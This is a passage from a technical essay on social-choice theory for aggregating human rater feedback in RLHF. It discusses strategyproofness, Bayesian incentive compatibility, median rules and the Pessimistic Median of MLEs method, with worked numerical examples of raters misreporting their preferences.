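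The Minimal Compromise rule has the lowest ratio in Lederer's comparison, 7 for nine responses. It orders responses by the worst position any rater gives them, so a response that everyone ranks in the top three finishes ahead of one that somebody ranks last. The rule is a poor choice for a large group because any one rater can push a response to the bottom by ranking it last. With hundreds of raters, most responses might be ranked last by someone, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide their order.

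### Do the conditions hold for real feedback?

A language model can produce far more than three responses, so the condition that there be at least three alternatives is easily met. It is less clear that raters can have every possible ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain every ranking by giving each response its own feature, but in practice a few features may explain much of what raters want.

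If rewards depend only on brevity and rise or fall steadily with it, only two rankings are possible, however many responses there are. With two features, such as brevity and warmth, at most 90 of the 3.6 million conceivable rankings of ten responses are possible. But two features allow all six rankings of three responses, unless the three lie on a straight line, so the theorem applies in full to a developer choosing between those three.

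Suppose the developer instead offers all four combinations of brief or long and warm or cold. If rewards are a weighted sum of the two features, only eight of the 24 rankings are possible, and separate majority votes on length and warmth are strategyproof without a dictator. This result requires the weighted sum to match raters' preferences. It doesn't match those of a rater who likes warmth only in brief answers, and that rater could have a reason to lie about warmth if they expected long answers to win.

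The theorem also assumes that each rater has a settled ranking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how a question is framed. This doesn't remove the incentive problem, because a rater with a clear preference when labelling may still gain by misreporting it. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether annotations measure real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

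The worst case behind the 1/k bound is atypical, because it requires one rater's favourite response to be almost worthless to everyone else while another response is nearly as good for that rater and excellent for the rest. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on most comparisons, so a model that followed one of them would often have suited the others too. On contested political questions, a single rater's choice could be much further from what most people want. The bound therefore describes what a strategyproof rule can guarantee across all possible preferences, and does not predict how much welfare would be lost with a particular group.

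The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also does not show how often lying would help, or by how much. A rule fails to be strategyproof if one rater could gain slightly by lying in one unlikely situation. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, point out that the theorem does not address how difficult manipulation is either. They study benchmarks, collections of tests that developers use to compare AI models, and treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. A developer can "bribe" a voter by training a model on that test.

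Finding the smallest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, so no known method is fast in every case. But Gordienko and colleagues still calculated the smallest number of tests needed on real leaderboards. One leaderboard had 4,507 models and 24 tests. When models were ranked by mean win rate, which gives the same order as the Borda count if there are no ties, the median model would have to train on 22 tests to come first. It would need 13 tests when models were ranked by average score, and 12 when they were ranked by median score.

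Buying votes is different from misreporting your own, so these numbers don't carry over to raters. They do show that rules the same theorem proves manipulable can differ greatly in how much effort they take to exploit. Developers could similarly count how many raters, and how many of their comparison labels, would have to change to alter the trained model's answer. This would assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's labels, which real raters seldom do.

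## Whether equilibrium truthfulness escapes the impossibility

A developer who cannot pay or charge raters could try to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by settling for Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), which requires only that honesty be a rater's best strategy on average when the other raters are honest. How much this helps depends mainly on what the developer assumes raters believe about each other's rankings. Many ordinary voting rules satisfy the ordinal version of BIC if raters think every ranking is equally likely, but under almost any other independent beliefs, only dictatorial rules satisfy it.

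### Equal odds and nearly equal odds

Both results come from Majumdar and Sen's 2004 paper, which uses ordinal BIC, a condition d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced in 1988. Ordinal BIC requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a rater's ranking.

With equal odds, a rule passes if it satisfies neutrality and elementary monotonicity. Neutrality means that relabelling the responses relabels the winner in the same way. Elementary monotonicity means that a winning response still wins if one rater moves it up a place. Plurality and the Borda count have both properties if their tie-breaking is also neutral.

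Dasgupta and Mishra's proof for assignment problems shows why these properties are enough. Under equal odds, a neutral rule makes a response's chance of winning depend only on where you rank it, and monotonicity ensures that this chance never increases as you go down your ranking. In a plurality vote among three raters choosing between three responses, with ties broken by lot, the response you vote for wins 63% of the time and each of the others wins 18.5% of the time. If you lie, you give the 63% chance to a response you like less, and your favorite's chance falls to 18.5%.

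*A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms* (Mishra, 2014) states the negative result for rules that don't use chance, choose among at least three responses, and pick a response whenever every rater ranks it first. If raters may have any ranking and their beliefs are independent and generic, the only such rules that are ordinally BIC are dictatorial. Beliefs are generic if no two different sets of possible rankings for the other raters have exactly the same total probability. Beliefs picked at random are generic with probability 1, but beliefs that give every ranking equal probability are not.

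A plurality vote in which rater 1's choice breaks ties shows how a small departure from equal odds can matter. Suppose rater 2 is deciding whether to vote for A or B. This affects C's chances only if rater 1 votes for C, in which case C wins unless rater 3 votes the same way as rater 2. If rater 2 ranks the responses A, B, C, honesty is therefore the best way to avoid C only if rater 3 is at least as likely to vote for A as for B. If rater 2 ranks them B, A, C, rater 3 must be at least as likely to vote for B as for A. Honesty is the best way to avoid C under both rankings only if rater 3 is equally likely to vote for A and B.

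The same two opposing conditions apply whenever a rater swaps two neighbouring responses in a ranking. Together they require a third response to be equally likely to win before and after the swap. Under generic beliefs, the two probabilities can be equal only if they come from the same cases, so the swap never changes whether the third response wins. Mishra shows that the only rules left are strategyproof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem those are dictatorships.

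Honesty can still be the best strategy for most raters when the odds are slightly unequal. In the example, suppose raters 1 and 3 each favour A with probability 33%, B with 34% and C with 33%. Suppose also that rater 2 prefers A to B and places no value on C. Rater 2 then gains by lying only if B is worth more than 99% as much to them as A. Few people would be so close to indifferent, so a developer who cares about typical raters can reasonably give the theorem less weight than the word "dictatorial" suggests.

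Mishra also shows that honesty can be an equilibrium under very strange rules. Suppose three raters vote between x and y. If they all agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the response with fewer votes wins. If the raters favour x with probabilities of 49%, 47% and 43%, honesty is an equilibrium. For example, when the first rater favours x, they get it 50.4% of the time by being honest and 49.6% by lying. The rule isn't strategyproof, and it would be hard to defend to the majority it overrules. Requiring elementary monotonicity excludes this rule and makes ordinal BIC under generic beliefs coincide with strategyproofness again, even when raters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has an ideal point on a line and likes responses less the further they lie from it. Being limited to strategyproof rules is a much smaller loss for single-peaked preferences, since some of those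 rules treat all raters equally.

Randomized rules offer another escape from the impossibility. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, find rules for two voters that are ordinally BIC under generic beliefs, treat both voters alike and are not random dictatorships.

### Beliefs that treat all other raters alike

Generic beliefs give different raters different odds, but someone who knows nothing about the other raters individually would probably give them all the same odds. Economists call such beliefs independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each of the other raters' rankings is a separate draw from the same distribution. In 2011 Andrew McLennan proved an impossibility for these beliefs too. It applies to rules that treat all raters alike, choose among at least three responses, and never select a response when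 every rater prefers the same alternative to it. If such a rule makes honesty best under every i.i.d. belief, it must be the random dictatorship that draws each rater with equal probability.

Under a single i.i.d. belief, a gain in one case can cancel a loss in another. McLennan's condition prevents this because it covers all i.i.d. beliefs. As before, a rater's swapping A and B must leave C's chance of winning unchanged, now under every such belief. That chance is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different rankings, with one term for each way the other raters might divide among them. Two polynomials that are equal for all probabilities must match term by term, so the swap cannot change C's chance however the other raters divide.

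Letting the rule occasionally choose a bad response does very little to escape the impossibility, as Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) show in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*. They require only that each response wins with probability 1 − ε or more for at least one set of rankings that all put it first. Whatever rankings the raters submit, every response's chance of winning must then lie within a constant times ε of its chance under random dictatorship. The constant doesn't depend on the number of raters. Adding error terms to McLennan's proof would have given a bound that grows with that number. With 1,000 raters and an ε of 0.001, such a bound could be as large as 1, which would exclude nothing.

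Another option is to tolerate small gains from lying. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) reviews how small these gains can be. With n voters, reasonable rules exist if a voter may gain an amount on the order of 1/n, but Gibbard's limits on lotteries apply again if the permitted gain shrinks faster than 1/n². For deterministic rules, a version of McLennan's theorem holds if the permitted gain under i.i.d. beliefs shrinks faster than 1/n^1.5. Leaving constants aside, for an election with 10,000 voters these thresholds are one part in 10,000, in 100 million and in a million, respectively. Many voters would presumably not bother to lie for gains this small.

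The same paper gets exact honesty by instead requiring voters' beliefs to be coarse, meaning that they use only probabilities from a fixed grid, such as whole percentages. A voter who thinks that two candidates differ in popularity must then think they differ by at least some minimum. Even with this restriction, ordinary plurality can still reward dishonest votes. A voter may support C but believe that everyone else is equally likely to vote for A or B. With 10,000 other voters, A and B would then tie about 0.8% of the time, and a vote for C gives up the chance to break the tie.

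Leung and colleagues address this by holding the vote in rounds. A candidate who leads by a clear margin, roughly the square root of the number of voters, wins. Otherwise, the rule eliminates everyone who trails the leader by more than the margin and recounts the first choices among those who remain. When it can eliminate nobody else, it holds a plurality vote. In the example, the rule eliminates C in the first round, and the voter can then help A without having lied. In a large enough electorate, voters with coarse beliefs have only an exponentially small chance of affecting who is eliminated. The final rule removes the remaining incentive to lie by switching, with a tiny probability, to another rule under which every lie hurts the voter. This step also assumes that a voter's utilities for any two candidates are either equal or differ by at least a minimum amount.

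The construction is meant for electorates of more than about 10,000 people, whereas about 40 raters worked on InstructGPT. It also depends on people rounding their beliefs, and Leung and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that they do. A company with precise polling data could not assume that its raters also round theirs.

A developer can sometimes do better than random dictatorship if raters' behaviour may depend on their beliefs about each other. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, prove that rules allowing this can make some voters better off than random dictatorship without making any worse off. Suppose that two raters have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to one rater and 0 to the other, and that both value a compromise at 0.8. A developer could choose the compromise if both raters accept it, and otherwise choose the favourite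 of a randomly drawn rater. If both accept, each gets 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they would expect under random dictatorship. But a rater who thought that the other shared their favourite would refuse, so a rater's best strategy depends on their beliefs.

### Raters who expect others to agree with them

People's own preferences often influence what they expect of others. A rater who likes A best may think that A is popular, while one who likes B best may think that B is. In the plurality vote with rater 1 as tie-breaker, this difference in beliefs resolves the conflict between the two conditions. For honesty to be optimal, the rater who prefers A to B must think that rater 3 leans towards A, and the one who prefers B must think that rater 3 leans towards B. Both conditions can hold by a margin, so a small error about beliefs no longer creates a reason to lie.

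*Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015) proves a general result of this kind. Each rater believes, for every number k, that the others are more likely to all share the rater's own top k responses than to all share any other top k. Some such beliefs, arbitrarily close to uniform, make every neutral rule that satisfies elementary monotonicity and respects unanimity ordinally BIC, and the rule stays so when the beliefs change slightly. These rules include plurality and the Borda count with neutral tie-breaking.

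The beliefs in their construction may not come from one common prior, though the differences between raters' priors can be arbitrarily small. A developer also can't rely on every form of positive correlation. Majumdar and Sen (2021) prove in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* that an efficient rule must be dictatorial if it makes honesty best under all positively correlated beliefs.

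Positive correlation seems plausible for matters of taste among similar people, but less so for raters who know they hold a minority view. A supporter of an unpopular policy who labels answers about it may correctly expect most others to disagree, which gives that rater a reason to abandon a first choice for a second.

### Strength of preference

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that, without payments, a rule is both ex ante Pareto efficient and BIC only if it is dictatorial. A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would give everyone at least as much expected utility, and someone more, judged before anyone knows their own preferences. The result holds even for rules that use how much raters care, which rankings leave out. It applies to any number of raters and options, including two,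 and allows any correlation between raters, provided that their utilities have a continuous distribution in which every combination between 0 and 1 is possible.

The proof has two steps. First, an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, with fixed weights. Second, unless one rater has all the weight, some rater has a positive weight of no more than half. Whatever the others report, that rater never loses by giving their favourite a 1 and their least favourite a 0, and on average they gain.

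For example, suppose two raters have equal weight and utilities of (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) for A, B and C. If both report honestly, B wins with a total of 1, while A and C each get 0.9. If the first rater instead reports (1, 0.5, 0), A wins with a total of 1.3, which raises that rater's utility from 0.5 to 0.6. Like the shift of reward that Sun and colleagues found, this exaggeration requires no knowledge of the other raters.

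Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this lie, but Kikuchi and Koriyama mention a result by Börgers and Postl (2009) in which the problem persists. Two people rank three options in opposite orders, and only the value of the middle option, B, is private. Suppose the rule chooses B if its reported values add up to more than 1, and otherwise tosses a coin between A and C. Someone who values B at 0.6 prefers it to the coin toss, which is worth 0.5, so they do better by reporting 1. If the other person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this lie raises expected utility from 0.56 to 0.6.

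These examples also show that a truthful rule choosing between x and y can respond to which one a rater prefers but, on average, not to how strongly. Each report gives x some probability of winning, averaged over what the other raters may want. A rater who slightly prefers x and one who desperately wants it would both choose the report that makes this probability highest, so a BIC rule has to give them the same probability.

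With three or more options, a truthful rule can use a little more information. Doubling all of a rater's utilities doesn't change which report is best for them, so the rule can't use the overall scale of those utilities. But raters differ in whether they would prefer B for certain or a gamble between A and C, and a rule can respond to that. Kikuchi and Koriyama attribute the general version of this limit to Ehlers and colleagues (2020), who assume that the rule also satisfies a continuity condition. Kim shows that if the alternatives and the voters are each symmetric in advance, some truthful rule that uses strength of preference achieves more total welfare than any rule based on rankings.

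The limit on scale is a particular problem for methods such as Pessimistic Social Welfare, which add up a separate reward function for each rater. The size of a rater's rewards affects the trained model, so raters have reason to exaggerate it. A reward model fitted to pooled choices is less exposed to exaggeration, but raters may still gain by lying about which response they prefer.

Groups face the same temptation. In *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022), each group has a fixed voting weight and decides how to divide it between two options. Putting all its weight on the option most of its members prefer is a dominant strategy for each group. But if no group has half the total weight, some other arrangement would make every group better off.

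Suppose a company trains a model for three departments with equal weight, and each department's support for x is equally likely to be any percentage. Measure a department's result by the share of its members who get their way minus the share who don't:

| How departments divide their weight | Average result |
|---|---|
| All in proportion to members' views | 0.27 each |
| One puts everything on its majority's choice | 0.375 for that department, 0.17 for each of the others |
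| All put everything on their majority's choice | 0.25 each |

Each department gains by exaggerating its members' agreement, but all three lose when they all do it. A contract requiring proportional reports would help everyone, though the company would have to check the departments' internal votes to enforce it.

A developer may be able to recover strength of preference by combining many decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), cited by Kikuchi and Koriyama, showed that linking independent copies of a decision can come close to any ex ante efficient rule. Roughly, each person gets a fixed budget of reports that matches how often each preference should occur. If people feel strongly about one prompt in five, a rater with 100 prompts could mark only 20 preferences as strong. Exaggerating on one prompt uses up a mark that the rater might need for another. The method fits RLHF in that raters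 label many prompts, but it requires the developer to know how often strong preferences occur and preferences on different prompts to be independent. Independence fails for someone who feels strongly about a whole topic.

### Two responses and the equivalence results

With two responses and independent raters, the Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) rule with the highest total welfare is a weighted majority vote, which is also strategyproof. Azrieli and Kim proved this in 2014, and *Symmetric reduced form voting* (Lang and Mishra, 2023) describes the result. If the raters are alike before their preferences are known, the rule becomes a vote in which one of the responses must reach a quota to win.

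The quota can allow for how much people usually care. In the earlier example, 73 raters barely preferred x and 27 strongly preferred y. If the developer knows that supporters of x typically gain 0.1 from getting their way and supporters of y gain 1, x should win only with at least 91 of the 100 votes. With 73 votes for x, y wins, and average utility is 0.64 instead of 0.44. Nobody can gain by lying, because an extra vote for x never makes x lose. The developer needs to learn these typical strengths from a source other than comparisons.

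Economists have found a broader equivalence in some settings with payments. Mishra cites work by Manelli and Vincent (2010) and Gershkov and colleagues (2013) on single-object auctions and certain other problems in which one number describes each person's type. Every BIC rule in these settings has a strategyproof counterpart that gives each type the same expected result, so the developer can insist on strategyproofness without reducing anyone's expected utility.

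Lang and Mishra prove a similar equivalence for votes between two responses, without payments, when raters are independent and the rule treats them alike. But the two rules match only on average and can differ greatly in individual cases. One example is a rule that follows the minority unless everyone agrees, used with three raters who each favour x with probability 49%. An honest vote barely helps a rater under this rule, since voting for x raises its chance of winning only from 49.98% to 50.02%. A strategyproof rule can reproduce these averages by holding a majority vote less than 0.1% of the time and otherwise tossing a coin. Unlike the original rule, however, it often fails to give the raters what they unanimously want. The equivalence fails if the developer insists on respecting unanimity.

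A language model's behaviour also has many dimensions, and a rater's preferences about it rarely reduce to one number. The equivalence results therefore have little bearing on training a whole model, although they may apply to a single adjustable feature.

### Large populations

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a condition between strategyproofness and BIC in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). Suppose the other participants' reports are independent draws from one distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for any such distribution and any ε above zero, nobody can gain more than ε on average by lying once there are enough participants. In the earlier notation, with n participants,

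E[u(f(t, R); t)] ≥ E[u(f(s, R); t)] − ε

for every t and s, once n is large enough. Participants don't need to know the right distribution, because the condition covers all of them. But they do have to be uncertain about the exact reports, and the required number of participants may depend on the distribution.

In markets, this condition separates good rules from bad ones. If many buyers bid for identical items and every winner pays the same market price, a small buyer hardly affects the price and can bid what the item is worth to them. If winners pay their own bids, buyers do better by bidding less than that, however many buyers there are. The second auction fails the condition because a winner's bid still determines what they pay.

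All raters share one trained model, so in a large population each has almost no effect on anything they care about. Most ordinary voting rules therefore pass, including some that are easy to manipulate in a small group. How quickly a rater's influence disappears depends on what they believe. Leung and colleagues discuss an election in which every other voter supports A with probability exactly 51%. With a million voters, the chance of a tie is practically zero. But if the true percentage could be anything between 49 and 53, the chance is about 25 in a million.

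Even if each user's influence vanishes as the number of users grows, their lies can still add up to a large change in the result. Suppose 1,000 users rate how formal a chatbot should be from 0 to 10, and the company takes the mean. If 600 of them want a 6 and 400 want a 4, the honest mean is 5.2. If they all exaggerate by reporting 10 or 0, the mean becomes 6. Each lie moves the mean by only 0.004, so no user gains much, but together the lies move it by 0.8. Users who can change the result so little also have little reason to read carefully.

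The relevant population is the raters who influence a particular behaviour, and it may be much smaller than the total. If OpenAI's 40 raters for InstructGPT divided the work evenly, each supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons. But most comparisons had only one rater, so ten prompts on a narrow topic might reflect the views of ten people or fewer. On specialist topics, a single rater can have even more influence. Suppose a few pharmacists compare two ways of describing a drug's risks, and one of them labels half of the 200 comparisons. If the others prefer the first description by 70 to 30, this pharmacist can produce a majority of 130 to 70 for the second by choosing it every time.

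A reward model also learns from related topics, which may dilute the pharmacist's influence there or spread it to other drugs. Reports may also not be independent, since raters who follow an organised campaign act more like one person with many votes. Before relying on the size of its rater pool, a developer could calculate what share of the comparisons on each topic came from the busiest rater or from any group likely to act together.

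## Median rules for learned rewards

One way to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to assume that raters never hold certain rankings. The best-known rule for such cases picks the median of the raters' ideal points. It is strategyproof, needs no payments and treats all raters alike. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt it to RLHF by taking medians of the weights that raters place on features of a response. Their guarantees avoid the 1/k bound, but only if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others.

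### The median of five ratings

A rater's preferences are single-peaked if the outcomes can be ordered along a line, the rater has one favourite point (the peak), and, of any two outcomes on the same side of the peak, the rater prefers the one closer to it. If a rater with such preferences has an ideal formality of 6 out of 10, they prefer 7 to 8 and 5 to 4, but may rank 5 and 8 either way. Someone who likes very short and very long answers but dislikes medium ones does not have single-peaked preferences about length.

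In one example, five users rate how formal a chatbot should be. Four report 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the fifth wants a 6.

| Fifth user's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 5.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4 |

As before, the fifth user can bring the mean to exactly 6 by reporting 10. But the median depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it, so changing the report from 6 to 10 doesn't affect it. The fifth user's report can only move the median between 4 and 5, and an honest 6 already makes it 5, the closest possible value to 6.

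The median also requires only that the options be ordered, so it works for labels such as "casual", "neutral" and "formal", which have no mean. Dietrich and List defend it on democratic grounds because, with an odd number of people, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports again gives raters an incentive to misreport. If one rater wants 0 and another wants 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and the first can get 0 by reporting −1. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give this example in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* and note that adding a fictitious voter solves the problem.

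Hervé Moulin also used fictitious voters in a theorem published in 1980. Among rules that ask raters only for their peaks, the strategyproof, efficient and anonymous ones are exactly those that add fixed votes from fictitious voters to the real votes and take the median. With n raters, n − 1 fixed votes are enough to produce every such rule. Dropping the efficiency requirement raises the number to n + 1 and also allows rules that ignore the raters altogether.

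For the five honest reports of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, four fixed votes can produce very different results:

| Fixed votes | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0, two at 10 | 5 | Takes the ordinary median |
| Four at 0 | 2 | Takes the lowest report |
| Four at 10 | 9 | Takes the highest report |
| Four at 7 | 7 | Keeps 7 unless all five users want less or all want more |

A company could therefore protect a default setting without giving anyone a reason to lie.

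### Several features and the choice of axes

A model has more than one adjustable feature, so the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. It remains strategyproof under an extension of single-peakedness in which a rater prefers one outcome to another if the first lies between the second and the rater's ideal on every feature. A lie can only leave each median where it is or move it away from the rater's ideal, so the honest outcome lies between the ideal and any outcome a lie could produce.

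*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) applies this condition to groups that choose a range, such as a minimum and maximum length for answers. The condition requires that someone whose ideal is 100–300 words prefer 120–350 to 150–400. With an odd number of people, taking the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategyproof. No rule has all three properties when the number of people is even.

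The condition lets raters care more about one feature than another, but their ideal for one feature must not depend on the other features. For example, a rater's ideal might be medium length and medium formality, but they might also want long answers to be formal and short ones to be casual. If the other raters' reports will make answers long anyway, this rater gains by asking for more formality than their ideal.

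The result also depends on which features the developer chooses to measure. Suppose three raters have ideal points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) for brevity and warmth. The median of each feature is 0, so the outcome is (0, 0). If the developer instead measures the sum and difference of brevity and warmth, the sums are 0, 4 and 4, and the differences are 0, 4 and −4. The medians are then 4 and 0, which correspond to (2, 2) in the original features. Both versions are strategyproof if raters care only about straight-line distance from their ideal. The developer can therefore change the outcome by choosing different features, even when every rater reports truthfully.

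Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves that other reasonable rules cannot avoid this choice. The theorem assumes that raters judge outcomes by straight-line distance and that the rule doesn't use chance. The rule must also satisfy four conditions besides strategyproofness:

- It treats all raters alike.
- If everyone has the same ideal point, it picks that point.
- If every report shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so does the outcome.
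- No single rater can drag the outcome arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed.

Every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes. On each axis, it sorts the reports and takes the value at a fixed rank, such as the third lowest of seven. The rank can differ between axes, but it is never the lowest or the highest.

Similar theorems already existed for the plane, and for more dimensions when raters with the same ideal point may weigh the features differently. Those differences in weighting already single out particular axes, but straight-line distance does not, so in Jia's theorem the axes follow from strategyproofness and the other conditions on the rule.

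Jia also proves that with three or more raters, no anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median, measured by the total distance from the outcome to the raters' ideal points. For years, the best known limit on the median's total was √d times the lowest possible (10 times for 100 features), where d is the number of features. Gravin (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, replaced √d with a constant that doesn't depend on d. For straight-line distance, the exact limit is √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55.

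Treating raters unequally can help when there are few of them. With four raters and at least three features, counting one rater's report twice lowers the worst-case factor from at least 1.49 to 1.41. The advantage disappears as the number of raters grows.

A developer who doesn't want to choose the axes could draw them at random. For two features, Song (2026) shows in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* that the group's expected loss is then at most √2 times the lowest possible, where the loss is the square root of the summed squared distances.

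### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the raters' ideal points. For the three raters with ideals (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), it is about (0.85, 0.85), with a total distance of 7.7, compared with 8 for the coordinate-wise median on the original axes and 8.5 on the rotated ones. The geometric median also stays in the same place however the developer rotates the axes.

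Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, works on Tournesol, a project that recommends online videos based on volunteers' judgements. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median as the point where the voters' pulls cancel out, if each voter pulls the result towards their report with the same force regardless of distance. This makes the rule robust to attacks, because even a colluding minority can't move the geometric median wherever it likes, whereas a single voter can move a mean anywhere.

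The geometric median is not strategyproof in more than one dimension, because a voter can misreport to change the direction of their pull on the result, even though they can't increase its strength. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that for any number, however large, there is a case where honesty leaves the result that many times further from a voter's ideal than the best lie would. This can happen when the other reports fall close to a line, as they might on a polarised issue. The voter then does best to report something closer to that line. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised than people's real views, which increases the incentive to lie, and the result may end up reflecting only the polarised issue.

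Large gains from misreporting require the voter's ideal to lie in a very particular place, so they may be rare. With many voters and a smooth distribution of reports, the possible gain is limited, and the limit is lower when opinion is spread evenly in all directions. In a simulation with 500,000 reports on two features and a strategic bloc with 1% of the voting power, the gain rose as the researchers stretched the distribution in one direction. Rescaling the features before taking the geometric median can reduce the incentive to misreport, but nobody has a general method for finding the right scale.

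The coordinate-wise median can produce an impossible answer when features are linked. If three raters each want the whole answer devoted to a different topic, their ideal shares are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median gives every topic a share of zero, which is impossible because the shares must add up to one, while the geometric median gives each topic a third.

In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts' median estimates are €106,000 for output per worker, 26 million for the number of workers and €2,900 billion for GDP, but the first two figures imply a GDP of only €2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues are linked in this way, every rule that is always consistent, treats people alike and is neutral between any two positions that divide the group can be manipulated. A median rule for RLHF therefore has to assume that the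 features are not linked.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

RLHF raters usually compare responses instead of reporting an ideal point, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use the comparisons to estimate each rater's weights on d known features. Their method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make that rater's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
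2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, meaning a region that very probably contains the rater's true weights. The region shrinks as the rater labels more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each rater's confidence set and take the median of each weight. Repeating this for every possible pick produces a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, calculate the reward under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

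Suppose the only feature is warmth, which the model can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and three raters have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. For simplicity, let the estimates match the reported weights exactly, with the same margin of error for each rater:

| Margin of error | Second rater's reported weight | Possible medians | Warmth chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 (honest) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 (honest) | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0 |
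| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 |

With the smaller margin, every possible median is positive, so the method makes the model as warm as it can. With the larger margin, the median could be positive or negative, so the method cautiously chooses 0. The second rater would prefer more warmth and can get it by exaggerating, which raises their reward from 0 to 0.3. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. Once the margin falls below 0.3, the second rater has no reason to exaggerate.

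Exaggeration of this kind does little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their bound on the welfare loss still holds whichever dominant strategy raters use, honest or not. Such a strategy may inflate a weight but never reverses its sign, so its only effect is to protect the sign from estimation errors.

### Why the features must vary independently

The guarantees assume that the average features the model can achieve form a hyperrectangle, meaning that the developer can set each feature's average anywhere between its minimum and maximum, regardless of the other features. The best policy for a given set of median weights then maximizes the average of each feature with a positive weight and minimizes the average of each feature with a negative weight.

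Only the signs matter, so with exact weights the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, which makes it fully strategyproof.

The earlier example with two raters violates the assumption. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) for brevity and warmth, and response b has (3/4, 0). By mixing them, the model can achieve any average on the line segment between these points. A box would also have to contain (3/4, 1/2), which is as brief as b and as warm as a, but no such response is available. The model can only become briefer by becoming colder, so the sizes of the median weights matter again.

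Adding a third rater with weights (1.5, 0.6) shows how a median rule can then fail. Rater 2 still has weights (0, 1).

| Rater 1's report | Median weights | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | (1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.6) | 1.05 | 1.125 |

By overstating how much they value brevity, rater 1 makes b win and raises their own reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

The proof of the 1/k bound also relies on linked features. It gives each response its own feature, so the model can produce one response more often only by producing others less often. The box assumption excludes such cases, so the bound does not apply to the method.

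Real features are often linked too. Answers that cite more sources or include more warnings are usually longer. With ten features, a box has 1,024 corners, each a different combination of extremes that the model must be able to achieve on average. The sides of the box must also line up with the features whose medians the developer takes. There is no particular reason to expect the internal features of a neural network to meet either condition.

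### How the guarantees scale

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two bounds, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The most that a rater can gain by lying is

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons that each rater labels and C is a constant. The coverage coefficient κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the features that a policy could produce. With a single feature that runs from −1 to 1, κ is 1 if the two responses in each pair differ by 1 on that feature, and 10 if they differ by only 0.1. A κ of 10 requires 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee, so developers should show raters pairs that clearly differ on every feature. Raters can't influence κ themselves, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers.

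The coefficient has to cover every possible policy because a liar might steer the model towards any of them. If the developer needs honesty only to be an equilibrium, the coefficient has to cover only the policy that the method chooses when everyone is honest.

If everyone is honest, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

C × √(d × log(k/δ)/k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

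where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only, for the rater whose comparisons cover it least well. The part with √(d/k) is the cost of using a median when welfare depends on the mean. The part with √(d/n) comes from errors in estimating the weights.

For ten features and perfect coverage (κ = κ* = 1), and leaving out the constants and logarithms, the bounds scale as follows:

| Raters (k) | Comparisons per rater (n) | Gain from lying, √(d/n) | Cost of the median, √(d/k) | Cost of estimation, k√(d/n) |
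|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13 |
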